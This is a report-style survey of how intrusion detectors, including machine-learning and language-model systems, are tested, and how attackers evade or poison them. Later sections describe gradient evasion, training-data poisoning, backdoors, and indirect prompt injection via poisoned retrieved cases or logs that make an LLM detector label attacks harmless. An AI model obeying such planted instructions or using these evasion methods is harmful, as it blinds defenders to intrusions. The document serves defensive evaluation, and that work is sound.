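In December 2020, the US Navy announced that FireEye had won $500,000 for its Network Security product with SmartVision, which had the lowest computed cost. According to the Navy, this cost covered attacks, labour and computing, and was calculated from how much of each campaign a tool detected, how quickly it did so, and how many true and false alerts it raised.

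The Navy and Oak Ridge have published no recall, false-alert counts or computed costs behind that score, and no results for the losing tools. A low total cost could mean that FireEye's product found more attacks than its rivals, raised fewer false alerts, or both. Another agency cannot tell from the announcement whether the winner would have fitted its own alert budget. Oak Ridge researchers did publish detailed results from the malware challenge and from a later challenge on SOAR products, which *Testing SOAR Tools in Use (2022)* describes.

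### StealthCup: attackers who lose points for every alert

In many tests, attackers have no particular reason to stay hidden. *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which the Austrian Institute of Technology gave them one. Fifty-two participants in 12 teams broke into identical copies of a company network monitored by four detection products. Nine teams came from security companies and three from research institutions.

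Each copy had 13 servers, with ordinary office systems at one end and an industrial controller for a simulated water pump at the other. Teams started with control of one office machine. They could try to create an administrator account for the whole office network, or go further and make the controller cause a simulated chemical spill. Eight teams created this account, but only one team reached the controller without login details from the organisers.

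Each alert added penalty points according to its severity and the product that raised it, and the team with the lowest total won. A critical alert from Suricata added 500 points, for example, while a low-severity alert from Wazuh, an open-source host-based system, added 0.05. Teams could follow their penalties live and restart with a clean score, although restarts after the first raised later penalties. The organisers had switched off all blocking, so the products could only raise alerts.

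The organisers ran four products in seven configurations. Wazuh and Suricata each ran with standard rules and with rules written for this network. A commercial EDR product ran in two configurations and a commercial network detector in one. Before the event, the organisers tested their planned attacks, and the tailored versions of Wazuh and Suricata detected every one. After the event, they compared the alerts with attack reports from three of the strongest teams. Eleven of the 32 attack techniques had raised no alert in any configuration.

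That drop is the competition's most useful result because it shows that success in a rehearsal is weak evidence of success against attackers who can adapt. In one case, the EDR product detected an ordinary administrative command when a team ran it one way, but missed the same command when run through a different tool. In another, the organisers had planted decoy files that raised an alert when opened. Teams triggered these alerts in early attempts but seem to have avoided the files later.

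Each of the other 21 techniques raised an alert in at least one product, so missing 11 techniques does not mean missing a third of intruders. But an agency would have had to run the right product and pick out the right alert, which is harder when there are more false ones. Kern and colleagues checked every alert by hand for the same three teams.

| Product | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|
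| Wazuh (open source, host-based) | 68–95% |
| Suricata (open source, network) | 0–14% |
| Commercial EDR | 0% |
| Commercial network detector | 22–33% |

Kern and colleagues say in their summary that over 90% of the open-source tools' alerts were false. The detailed results support that only for Wazuh, and only for two of the three teams. Wazuh's figure also depends partly on what counts as an alert, since it records events such as successful logins as low-severity alerts. The commercial products raised fewer alerts in total, and the EDR product raised no false ones, but they also detected fewer of the attacks.

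The attackers' behaviour was realistic. CISA has published a list of the techniques that Volt Typhoon used against US infrastructure, and the teams used all 28 that were possible on the StealthCup network. But the conditions favoured the attackers. The teams could watch the defenders' alerts arrive and start afresh, which real intruders usually can't do. They also attacked from a machine outside the Windows domain, where the EDR product could not fully monitor it.

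StealthCup's most serious limit for judging learned detectors is that its network had almost no ordinary user activity. The products had few chances to raise a false alert, so a false-alert share of 0% in the competition could be far higher in a ministry. Kern and colleagues also excluded detectors that rely only on anomalies, because there was no normal behaviour to learn. Two vendors of such detectors, Darktrace and ExtraHop, declined to take part because their products need about 500 machines and devices to build a useful model of normal activity. StealthCup is therefore strong evidence that skilled people can get around rules, but it provides almost no evidence about whether anomaly detection would have caught them.

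### Microsoft's agent: alerts graded by customers

Live use provides the ordinary activity that StealthCup lacked. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, Freitas and Gharib (2026) evaluate a language-model agent that Microsoft runs for tens of thousands of organisations. The agent starts from an incident, a group of related alerts that Microsoft's security products have raised. It collects log data about the accounts and machines involved and summarises repetitive events. The model then proposes explanations, including harmless ones, and searches for evidence for and against each. If it finds malicious activity that the existing alerts don't cover, it raises a new alert.

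Over 120 days, customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts. They judged 871 true and 217 false, a precision of 80.1%. Precision was 81.0% for activity after a break-in and 72.9% for the break-in itself. There is less evidence at that earlier stage, and a malicious login can look much like an unusual but legitimate one. Many of the false alerts came from administrators' routine work.

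Four in five of the agent's alerts were true, compared with 1% in the worked example with 10 million flows, but the tasks are very different. The agent investigates only incidents that other detectors have flagged and Microsoft's software has prioritized, so attacks are far more common among them than in raw traffic. Its precision therefore depends partly on those detectors. It raised alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated.

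The grades are also a small and self-selected sample. About 1% or less of the organisations using the agent took part, and nobody knows how they chose which alerts to grade. The 80.1% figure is too high if they tended to grade alerts that had turned into serious cases, and too low if they mostly used the grades to complain. Freitas and Gharib's margin of about two percentage points either way covers only chance variation, not this selection. They did check that a few large customers had not dominated the sample, and the ten most active supplied 23% of the grades.

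Graded alerts provide even less information about missed attacks, because customers can grade only the alerts the agent raises. The agent raised 871 true alerts. Its recall would be 50% if it also missed 871 attacks and 9% if it missed 8,710, but the customers' grades and the 80.1% precision would be the same in both cases.

Freitas and Gharib therefore ran a separate test on ten complex incidents. They hid all the alerts from one phase of an attack and checked whether the agent could recover that activity from the remaining data. With GPT-5.4, it recovered 66% on average, with a precision of 97%. Its average F1 was 0.78, compared with 0.65 for the older GPT-4.1, which had produced the alerts that customers graded, so today's models would probably do better than the live figures suggest. Looking for evidence on both sides clearly helped, as a simpler version in which GPT-5.4 judged each log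 entry separately reached an F1 of only 0.52.

However, the 66% figure applies only to incidents where other alerts remained visible, so it doesn't measure the agent's recall for intrusions in general. Each incident had about ten of these alerts, which the agent used to decide where to look. It would not start investigating an intruder who triggered no alerts.

Microsoft also built the agent, employs both researchers and supplied the experts who marked the offline test. No outsider has repeated the measurement, though Freitas and Gharib disclose a good deal, including the failures, and often only vendors have access to data on this scale. The agent takes a median of 28 minutes per incident, with a median language-model cost of $2.04. It can therefore help an investigation but is too slow to stop an intruder who moves within minutes.

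### MITRE's evaluations: detection claims and harmless activity

Vendors most often cite the ATT&CK Evaluations in their advertisements, which the non-profit MITRE has run since 2018. MITRE's staff copy the methods of a known group of attackers step by step, and record whether each product detected each step and how well it described what was happening. They publish the results without ranking the vendors, who can then calculate their own scores.

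Those scores can make a product look much better than it is. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined CrowdStrike's claim that it had detected all 20 steps of the 2020 evaluation. Those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product had no record of 22 of these and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm. It raised an alarm for the remaining 64, so a SOC would have been alerted to 37% of the attacker's actions.

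Vendors can also prepare their products for the evaluations because MITRE names the attackers months ahead, as the German trade magazine IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* points out. Vendors may change settings during the test too, although MITRE marks any detection that appears only after such a change. The results therefore show what a product can detect when its maker knows which attacks to expect, and agencies rarely have that knowledge.

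For years, MITRE's published ATT&CK Evaluations results included little about false alarms. *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, from the research firm Forrester, describes how MITRE added harmless background activity in 2024 and began to track false positives. According to MITRE, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates, which means their products were more likely to flag a harmless action than a malicious one.

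The evaluation round that MITRE (2025) published in December 2025 imitated attacks by Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. Eleven vendors took part. One test consisted entirely of harmless activity, so any block was a mistake. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked something in this test. This is perhaps the most relevant part of the evaluation for a government considering automatic containment, because it counts interruptions to legitimate work and not just unnecessary alerts. However, it was a single short test, so it cannot be used to estimate the number of mistakes per day.

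Sophos still advertised useful alerts for 100% of the attack steps. The two results are compatible, since a product can flag every malicious action and also some harmless ones. Forrester noted that Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds of alerts in the detection tests, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful because they grouped related events into cases. CrowdStrike (2025) claimed full detection and no false positives.

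MITRE had to drop another test from that round because the attack, which changed which login systems a network trusts, was too difficult to distinguish from legitimate administration. If the people who staged the attack could not find a fair way to score the results, a detector on a working network will struggle with the same activity.

The number of vendors taking part fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks announced their withdrawal before the 2025 round. This makes it harder to compare the main products. Field Effect (2026), a security company, announced in May that it would join a 2026 round. Poireault (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and others have also joined a rival test by the British company SE Labs, with results due in January 2027. The Austrian organisation AV-Comparatives (2026) runs another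 regular test, which includes harmless administrative work. It names only the products that pass, so a buyer cannot learn how many failed.

### Attacks on working networks

Some organisations let testers attack their real networks. In 2026 CISA's testers gained control of the central Windows domains of two critical infrastructure organisations, and only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026). Two cases are too few to give a detection rate, but these exercises also test whether the people who receive an alert act on it, which most product tests leave out.

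The security company Picus ran 338 million simulated attack actions on customers' networks in the first half of 2026, and Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports the results. Defences blocked 69% of actions overall, but only 37% of those by a simulated intruder already inside the network. They stopped 85–90% of attempts to run code on other machines or gain higher privileges, but about 10% of attempts to map the network.

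Picus sells this kind of testing, and its customers may not be typical despite the huge number of simulations. A low blocking rate can also be reasonable, because ordinary software looks up machines and accounts all day and blocking every lookup would stop people from working. The simulations did not measure how much harmless activity the same defences blocked. However, the gap between loud and quiet actions is consistent with StealthCup's results, and it is bad news for agencies whose likely intruders are quiet.

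### What each test could measure

| Test | What it measured | What it could not measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI ATAC 1 (2019–20) | Recall and false positives on 100,000 files, including new malware | Intrusions without malware; products that need the internet; false alerts on an agency's own software |
| AI ATAC 2 (2020) | Detection of staged campaigns in real traffic, and false alerts, combined into one cost | Evidence in logs or on computers; outsiders cannot judge recall or false alerts, because the figures are unpublished |
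| StealthCup (2025) | Which techniques skilled attackers could use without an alert, and the share of alerts that were false | False alerts among working staff; anomaly-only detectors; attackers without live feedback |
| Microsoft's agent (2026) | Precision on alerts that customers chose to grade; recovery of hidden activity in ten known incidents | Intrusions that triggered no earlier alert; precision on ungraded alerts |
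| MITRE's evaluation (2025) | Detection of announced attackers' methods, and whether products blocked harmless activity in one test | Unannounced attackers; false alerts per day; vendors that stayed away |
| CISA's testers (2026) | Whether two real security teams noticed and contained an intrusion | A general detection rate; the performance of any one product |
| Picus simulations (2026) | How often defences on working networks blocked simulated attack actions | Harmless activity blocked by mistake; organisations that are not customers |

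## How can an attacker evade or corrupt a learned detector?

An attacker can evade a detector by disguising an attack so that it isn't flagged, or poison the detector by tampering with the data it learns from or consults. Researchers have demonstrated both many times. But most evasion experiments edit the numbers that describe a connection without changing the connection itself, so many published success rates are too high. Intruders also have easier ways to avoid a detector, such as logging in with a stolen password.

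### What the attacker knows and controls

The US government's terms for these attacks come from NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which classifies an attack by when it happens and what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

Poisoning usually happens during training, and evasion happens once the model is in use. A backdoor needs both. The attacker first plants training examples that teach the model to treat some pattern as harmless, and later includes that pattern in a real attack.

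NIST distinguishes three attacker goals. An integrity attack makes the model give the wrong answer the attacker wants, such as classifying a break-in as harmless. An availability attack makes the system unusable, for example by causing so many false alerts that the SOC switches the detector off. A privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data, which for an agency could include details of its internal traffic.

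The attacker's knowledge has three levels:

| Term | What the attacker knows | How an intruder might get there |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The training data, the model's design and its settings | Steals the model, or the agency uses a public one |
| Grey-box | Part of this, such as the features and the type of model | Reads the vendor's documentation or buys the same product |
| Black-box | Little or nothing, but may be able to submit inputs and observe verdicts | Notices which connections fail |

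NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That describes an online service that answers anyone, but an intrusion detector sends its verdicts to the SOC, not to whoever sent the traffic. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) therefore call it highly unrealistic that an outsider could see inside a deployed detector or query it. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises earlier black-box studies for assuming unlimited queries. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) adds that frequent probing can set off alerts. An agency that blocks traffic automatically loses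 some of this protection, because a dropped connection reveals the verdict to the attacker.

All attackers control at least some of their own traffic. They may also control part of the training data, because many anomaly detectors learn from whatever crosses the network. If a language model reads the logs, attackers control some of its input too, since anyone who visits a public website can choose the browser name that the server records.

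### Changing numbers and changing traffic

The standard evasion methods come from image recognition, where a program can change every pixel slightly and the result is still an image. Many of them use the model's gradient, which shows how a small change in each input affects the model's error. A network detector's input is a row of statistics that software computes from packets. A researcher can edit that row directly, but an attacker can change it only by sending different packets.

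Suppose a connection carries 20 packets and 12,000 bytes, an average of 600 bytes per packet. An evasion program lowers the detector's score by changing only the average, to 400. No real connection could produce these values, because 20 packets averaging 400 bytes total 8,000 bytes, not 12,000. Sending 12,000 bytes at that average would take 30 packets, which would also change the gaps between packets and perhaps the duration. Any of these changes, including the higher packet count, could raise the score again.

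Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. They set four conditions for a realistic attack, which *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises. The attacker must be able to make the change, the attack must still work, the change must survive preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. Success rates measured on edited rows are systematically too high because the tests leave out some or all of these conditions.

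In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) applied seven standard evasion methods to a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, then discarded rows that broke basic rules, such as a connection marked as both TCP and UDP. Up to 80.3% of the rows were invalid, depending on the method. Removing these rows reduced the harm to the detector by between 52% and 99.8% for most methods. The published filter does not check arithmetic like that in the example above, so some of the remaining rows may be impossible too. NSL-KDD is also very old, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to modern features.

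Other researchers think network constraints protect detectors less than this. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sheatsley and colleagues in which the constraints did not make detectors significantly more robust. The paper's own program finds features that depend little on the others and uses a generative model to make small, natural-looking changes to them. Across three datasets, its success rate was up to 29.93% higher than that of standard methods. This is good evidence that a careful attack can be more effective than a crude one, but the program still edits flow records, without anyone having to send the corresponding traffic.

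The most alarming results tend to come from experiments with few limits. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest that was 99.98% accurate on traffic from internet-connected devices. They then altered each feature by at most a hundredth of its standard deviation, using changes calculated against a different model, and the forest's accuracy dropped to about 27%. Harmless flows make up about the same share of that dataset, so the forest may have labelled nearly everything harmless.

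However, the 30 features in this experiment included the time of the flow and an encoded flow identifier. A tiny change to an encoded identifier doesn't correspond to any change in real traffic. The forest may also have relied on the time of a flow to recognise attacks, a shortcut that Roy and Minu found in another dataset. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes may not be possible in real traffic, so their recommendation to use neural networks instead of random forests needs testing with real packets.

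### Results under tighter limits

In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) moved each attack flow part of the way towards the average harmless flow. They ruled out the most obviously impossible flows by keeping the protocol fixed, packet counts as whole numbers and retransmitted bytes below the total. This attack requires knowing the features and the average of the harmless traffic, but nothing about the model. Atif and Ali used a version of UNSW-NB15 to test XGBoost and RoBERTa, a small language model that reads each flow as text.

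In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari et al. (2025) altered packets on a car's internal network. They tuned the packets against one detector and then tried them on five others, so their results show how much knowing the model helps an attacker. The table gives their results for one type of attack and one evasion method. It also gives Atif and Ali's results for flows moved 20% of the way towards the average. Some of the recall figures are calculated from other published numbers.

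| Detector | What the attacker knows | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (Atif and Ali) | Features and average harmless flow | 99.9% | 45% |
| RoBERTa (Atif and Ali) | Features and average harmless flow | 99.6% | 94% |
| Car network, target model (Longari et al.) | Everything about the model | 52% | 8% |
| Car network, five other models (Longari et al.) | A different model | 52–78% | 61–81% |

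The packets that almost always evaded the target model made all five other models more likely to raise an alert. The test used a car's network, which is much simpler than a ministry's, and evasion transferred better between models in some other studies. Still, an intruder who guesses wrong about which product an agency runs could become easier to detect.

Larger changes did not always work better in the test by Atif and Ali. When they moved the flows 40% of the way instead of 20%, XGBoost's recall went back up to about 70%. An attacker without access to the detector's verdicts could not tell which amount to choose. The defender would also have little warning, because XGBoost's false positive rate stayed at 0.57% throughout.

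RoBERTa resisted this attack better, but on traffic from a different network it flagged 78% of harmless flows, compared with 27% for XGBoost. It was also about 5,800 times slower, and its results come from a single training run.

Neither experiment sent altered flows through an ordinary computer network. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) came closer in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, using PANDA, a published evasion method that changes only the time gaps between packets. The target was a neural network trained to reconstruct harmless traffic from household devices. The attacker knew the model's type and features and had trained a substitute model.

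Packets altered with the PANDA method changed the detector's score while they stayed in the computer's memory. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the packets to a capture file and read them back, the score returned almost to its original, malicious level. The file stores times in whole microseconds, and each packet has to come after the previous one, so saving the packets undid much of the alteration. A working network also adds delays. PANDA's developers had reported that the method reliably evades detectors, and the disagreement is a good reason to ask whether any reported attack still works after its packets are saved and read back.

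### What defences against altered traffic gain and cost

Defences have a poor record in this field. NIST describes how one team bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another defeated 13 published defences. The usual mistake was to test a defence only against attackers who did not know about it.

Adversarial training is one of the few approaches that have worked reasonably well. Developers generate evasive examples, label them correctly and train the model on them. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a group of models trained this way detected 87.55% of generated evasive attacks on NSL-KDD and 91.24% on UNSW-NB15. The comparison models each worked alone and had no adversarial training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of combining models.

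According to NIST, adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary data. Even a small loss of accuracy could be serious for an intrusion detector. On the network with 10 million flows a day, raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would add 10,000 false alerts daily. A detection rate for evasive attacks is therefore hard to judge without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

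Another approach is to give the attacker fewer features to change. elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 neural network configurations against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Attacks on a network with one hidden layer and 30 features succeeded less than 30% of the time at a high attack strength. Against deeper networks with all 123 features, they succeeded more than half the time, even after adversarial training.

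Removing too many features hurt detection on unaltered traffic. The one-layer network's recall fell from 99.9% with 30 features to 94.7% with 12, and the share of its alerts that were false rose from 0.9% to 2.5%.

This defence calls for caution for two reasons. First, elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of its benefit to gradient masking, which means that the gradient gives the attacker's program little useful information. NIST reports that researchers have already defeated several defences based on gradient masking. Second, the defence used the features that best predicted attacks, not the ones that attackers would find hard to change. An agency would want features that both predict attacks well and are hard to change, so it would need to ask what an attacker would have to give up to alter each one.

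Bunzel and Siwakoti instead built two extra detectors that look for traces of tampering in the gaps between packets. One caught 99.7% of altered groups of packets with two false alarms in 39,058, and the other caught 98.6% with one false alarm in 1,342. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the first detector worked on altered data in memory, which nobody could send in that form, and the second worked on saved files, in which the alteration had already lost most of its effect. Bunzel and Siwakoti also assumed that the attacker did not know about either detector, and say that changing other features might evade both.

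Using several data sources makes evasion harder because an attacker who changes packet timing does not change the record of which programs ran on the server. The benefit depends on how the agency combines the alerts. Suppose evasion cuts a network sensor's recall to 45%, while a detector on the computers finds 70% of attacks and its misses are independent of the sensor's. If either can raise an alert alone, together they find 83.5% of attacks (1 − 0.55 × 0.30). If both must agree, they find only 31.5% (0.45 × 0.70), and an attacker needs to evade only one of them.

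Requiring both detectors to agree is a good way to reduce false alerts but a poor defence against evasion. Letting either detector raise an alert makes evasion harder, but if each produces 10,000 false alerts a day, the SOC may receive up to 20,000.

### Evasion without mathematics

Attackers can often avoid detection by rewording their commands, without calculating anything. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, examined 292 widely used public SIEM rules that look for suspicious commands on Windows computers. They ran the command each rule was meant to catch, then tried to reword it without changing its effect. They completely evaded 110 rules and partly evaded another 19, or 44% in total. Twelve other rules were faulty and did not detect what their writers intended.

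Anyone can download these rules and test commands against them in private. An attacker who correctly guesses that an agency uses them has close to white-box access without stealing anything.

Uetz and colleagues built AMIDES, a machine-learning system that detects commands written to evade SIEM rules. It compares each new command with the rules and with the network's past harmless commands, and raises an alert if the command is more like the rules. In a test on four weeks of events from an organisation with more than 50,000 users, it detected 70% of the researchers' 512 evasive events with no false alerts, although harmless events outnumbered malicious ones by about 145,000 to one. This is unusually strong evidence for a learned detector. But the researchers wrote the evasions to get past the rules, so the 70% may not hold against attackers who also try to get past AMIDES.

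A stolen password can make even rewording unnecessary. Suppose an intruder logs in from the owner's usual computer, during office hours, and opens only systems that the owner uses. The intruder's logins then have the same features as the owner's, and the detector flags both equally often at any threshold. Recall r therefore equals the false positive rate f, and the formula for precision becomes:

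precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × r) = b

In this case, a login that triggers an alert is no more likely to be an intruder's than one picked at random. Training cannot fix this, because the features contain no information about who is typing.

Most intruders eventually do something that the account's owner would not. Hopper, for example, looked for people who switch credentials to reach new machines. Administrators' accounts are harder to monitor because administrators routinely reach many machines and change their settings, and an intruder who uses the tools already installed looks much like an administrator. An agency can add other evidence, such as whether anyone approved a change, but a detector that reads only network traffic does not have it.

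### Do real attackers need to attack the model?

Many researchers conclude that intruders rarely need to attack the model itself. In 2022, Apruzzese and co-authors from industry and universities stated this view in a paper's title, "real attackers don't compute gradients". elShehaby and Matrawy cite the group's statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. Their own earlier paper, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), argues that such attacks are least practical against detectors that keep changing.

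Using a stolen password or rewording a command takes less effort than calculating an evasive change, because the attacker doesn't need to know the model or its verdicts. A calculated change may also fail when it is turned into real traffic.

The cases NIST describes support this view. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 evasive ones, whose makers had used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images. Several US state agencies used ID.me, a face recognition service, to check identities for unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, in which people wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. Researchers have also evaded commercial detectors of malware and of the traffic that controls it, but NIST lists these cases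 as demonstrations, not as attacks by criminals or spies.

However, successful evasion triggers no alert, so defenders are more likely to find the clumsy attempts. The phishing examples all came from samples the detector was already unsure about. A patient, state-backed group could also buy the product an agency uses and practise on it, and the StealthCup teams avoided many alerts once they could see them arrive. So the lack of known cases is better evidence about ordinary criminals than about the intruders that worry governments most.

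Cheap AI tools make every route easier for attackers, though probably not equally. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can break published defences against evasion by themselves, suggests that models might be much better at common exploits than at evading classifiers, because the internet has more teaching material on exploits. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is weak evidence of their current limits. Uetz and colleagues had to limit their study because checking rules by hand took so much effort. An AI tool could plausibly do that work for little money.

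AI tools can also help an attacker build a substitute model, but they don't by themselves provide the agency's traffic or the detector's outputs, and they can't make an impossible connection work. Agencies will probably see many more variants of familiar attacks before they see much traffic tuned to their own model.

### Poisoned training data

According to NIST, the first examples of poisoning in computer security were attacks in 2006 on a system that generated signatures for worms and in 2008 on spam filters. Researchers have since poisoned detectors of unusual network traffic.

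An attacker can corrupt a detector without breaking into the training server. Retraining on recent traffic can teach the detector to accept an intrusion, as in the example of nightly transfers from a benefits server.

Frequent retraining can make the problem worse. Suppose a detector accepts any nightly transfer up to 10% larger than the largest of the past month, and updates this limit every night. An attacker who sends the largest accepted transfer each night can more than double the limit in eight nights (1.1^8 = 2.14) without triggering an alert. A second limit that changes only with a person's approval would stop this, but it would also raise false alerts whenever legitimate transfers exceeded it, until someone approved an increase.

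Corruption can also come from outside the agency. NIST warns that a supplier of model technology may add malicious code. It also describes how one malicious participant can corrupt a model in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. Governments might find federated learning attractive because agencies would not have to share their traffic, but a compromised agency could weaken detection at all the others.

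The obvious defence is to vet the training data and wait until labels have settled before training, but the model then lags behind changes in the network. A method that tolerates some mistakes in the training data also helps, since no one can check every flow. Uetz and colleagues report that AMIDES still performed reasonably when the harmless events it learned from included some evasions.

### Poisoned reference cases and planted instructions

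A detector based on a language model may look up stored material each time it classifies a network flow, so an attacker can mislead it by corrupting that material, without altering its training. Apurba and colleagues tested this on their system, which retrieves the five most similar past cases from a store of 2,000. They assumed an attacker could add cases to the store, for example through an outside feed of threat information. The false cases described real attacks but were labelled "harmless".

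Their defence compares each case with the average of every category and ranks the case lower if its label does not fit. The table gives the macro-F1 with and without the defence.

| False cases added, as a share of the store | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The defence helped slightly at 1% but did not help from 5% upwards. At 30%, Apurba and colleagues report a "recovery" of 0.57, meaning that the defended system kept 57% of its original score, but the undefended system kept 62%. The defence also raised the false positive rate slightly at that level, from 8.3% to 8.4%. Lowering the rank of suspicious cases probably pushed out some useful ones too.

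One or two false cases had no effect because the model still had other cases to compare. But the original detector was so weak that the experiment is a poor guide to how much performance a good one would lose.

Apurba and colleagues also planted instructions in a stored case for the model to label the traffic harmless. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never addresses the model directly. When the model consulted only that case, the instructions changed its verdict 35% to 55% of the time, depending on their wording. When it also consulted four clean cases, the rate fell to between 0.6% and 2.4%.

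Consulting several cases protected the model much better than the purpose-built defence did. With a single case, the defence had no effect because there was no other case to rank above it. With five cases, it worsened the results for three of the five wordings, lowering F1 from 0.240 to 0.161 for one of them.

An agency can restrict who adds cases to the store, record where each case came from and give less weight to cases from outside feeds. Logs are harder to protect because they have to record what outsiders send. An intruder can plant instructions or a believable cover story in the logs to mislead a model that sorts alerts.

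## Can analysts or language models sort true alerts from false ones?

Somebody has to triage each alert, which means closing it or escalating it for investigation. Escalating a harmless alert wastes a colleague's time, but closing a true one is worse because it usually ends the investigation while the intruder carries on. In a small field study, analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, though they often couldn't explain it. Language models can close most false alerts, but they also close many true ones unless fixed rules limit what they may close.

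### What an analyst has to know

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. Some of the SOCs served government customers, and one belonged to a defence organisation.

The analysts said they started from an alarm and asked questions such as whether the activity was still going on and which programs were running on the server. The answers often depended on local knowledge that flow records don't contain. One team investigated a surge of unusual traffic and found that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Another looked into heavy traffic from a customer to an outside company and found that the customer had recently bought that company.

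The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's description of the SOC's alarms, not a measured rate. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts, and another found 50 in every 200. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of what analysts call false positives are benign triggers, meaning correct alarms with a harmless cause. For example, a signature may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. They use "false alarm" only for an alarm with no real security event behind it.

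The line between the two is not always clear. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale triggered a signature that detects database attacks by looking for those words. The signature matched as written, but one could just as well call it faulty.

The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers still matters because they have different remedies. False alarms require a better detector, while benign triggers require either better information about the organisation, such as a list of its machines and a record of recent changes, or an exception to the rule. Exceptions are risky because one that covers a backup server also covers an intruder who has taken over that server.

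Public bodies often find it harder to supply this information. Staff at SOCs with government customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that tight budgets delayed new tools. One of these SOCs had no SIEM, so its analysts had to search each system's logs separately. Some analysts could not see a customer's network diagrams because the diagrams were classified. Security clearance requirements also made recruitment harder.

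### Ignored alarms and borrowed verdicts

In the same survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. In interviews, analysts said they lost respect for products that raise an alarm without giving a usable reason, and had more confidence in rules they had written for their own network.

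Distrust of alarms may have contributed to the theft of card data from the US retailer Target in 2013. Target's new detection product correctly flagged the malware, and a SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had also switched off the product's ability to delete malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but nobody can measure how much fatigue contributed in a single case.

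Analysts can also accept an automated verdict too readily. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts on six real cases from their own SOC in German-speaking Europe. They had their usual tools and 30 minutes to judge each case true or false and explain why.

The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who called everything false would have scored 67%. On the two true cases, which involved malware contacting its controller and a malicious script, the analysts gave four wrong answers out of 24 and skipped one.

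Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. In one case, 11 analysts correctly recognised developers' traffic as harmless, but only one could say why. Some of the others confirmed that it had felt normal. For the true cases, some analysts repeated the name of the alert or noted that the EDR product had flagged the file as malicious. An analyst who copies a product's result adds no independent check and will probably repeat its mistakes.

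Neither confidence nor experience predicted good explanations. Participants often said information was missing, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the list of machines. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts had trouble finding and filtering information under time pressure. The study covers one SOC and gave analysts about five minutes per case, so it may understate what they can do with more time. Analysts can also judge an alert correctly but explain it poorly. Colleagues then can't check the reasoning or use it to write an exception that would stop the same false alert from returning.

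### Tools that gather the evidence

SOAR software can take over some of this searching. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use*, Oak Ridge researchers tested six commercial products for the US Navy. The 24 participants, 21 of them from four Navy SOCs, spent more than 200 hours in total investigating staged incidents on an artificial network, with and without the products.

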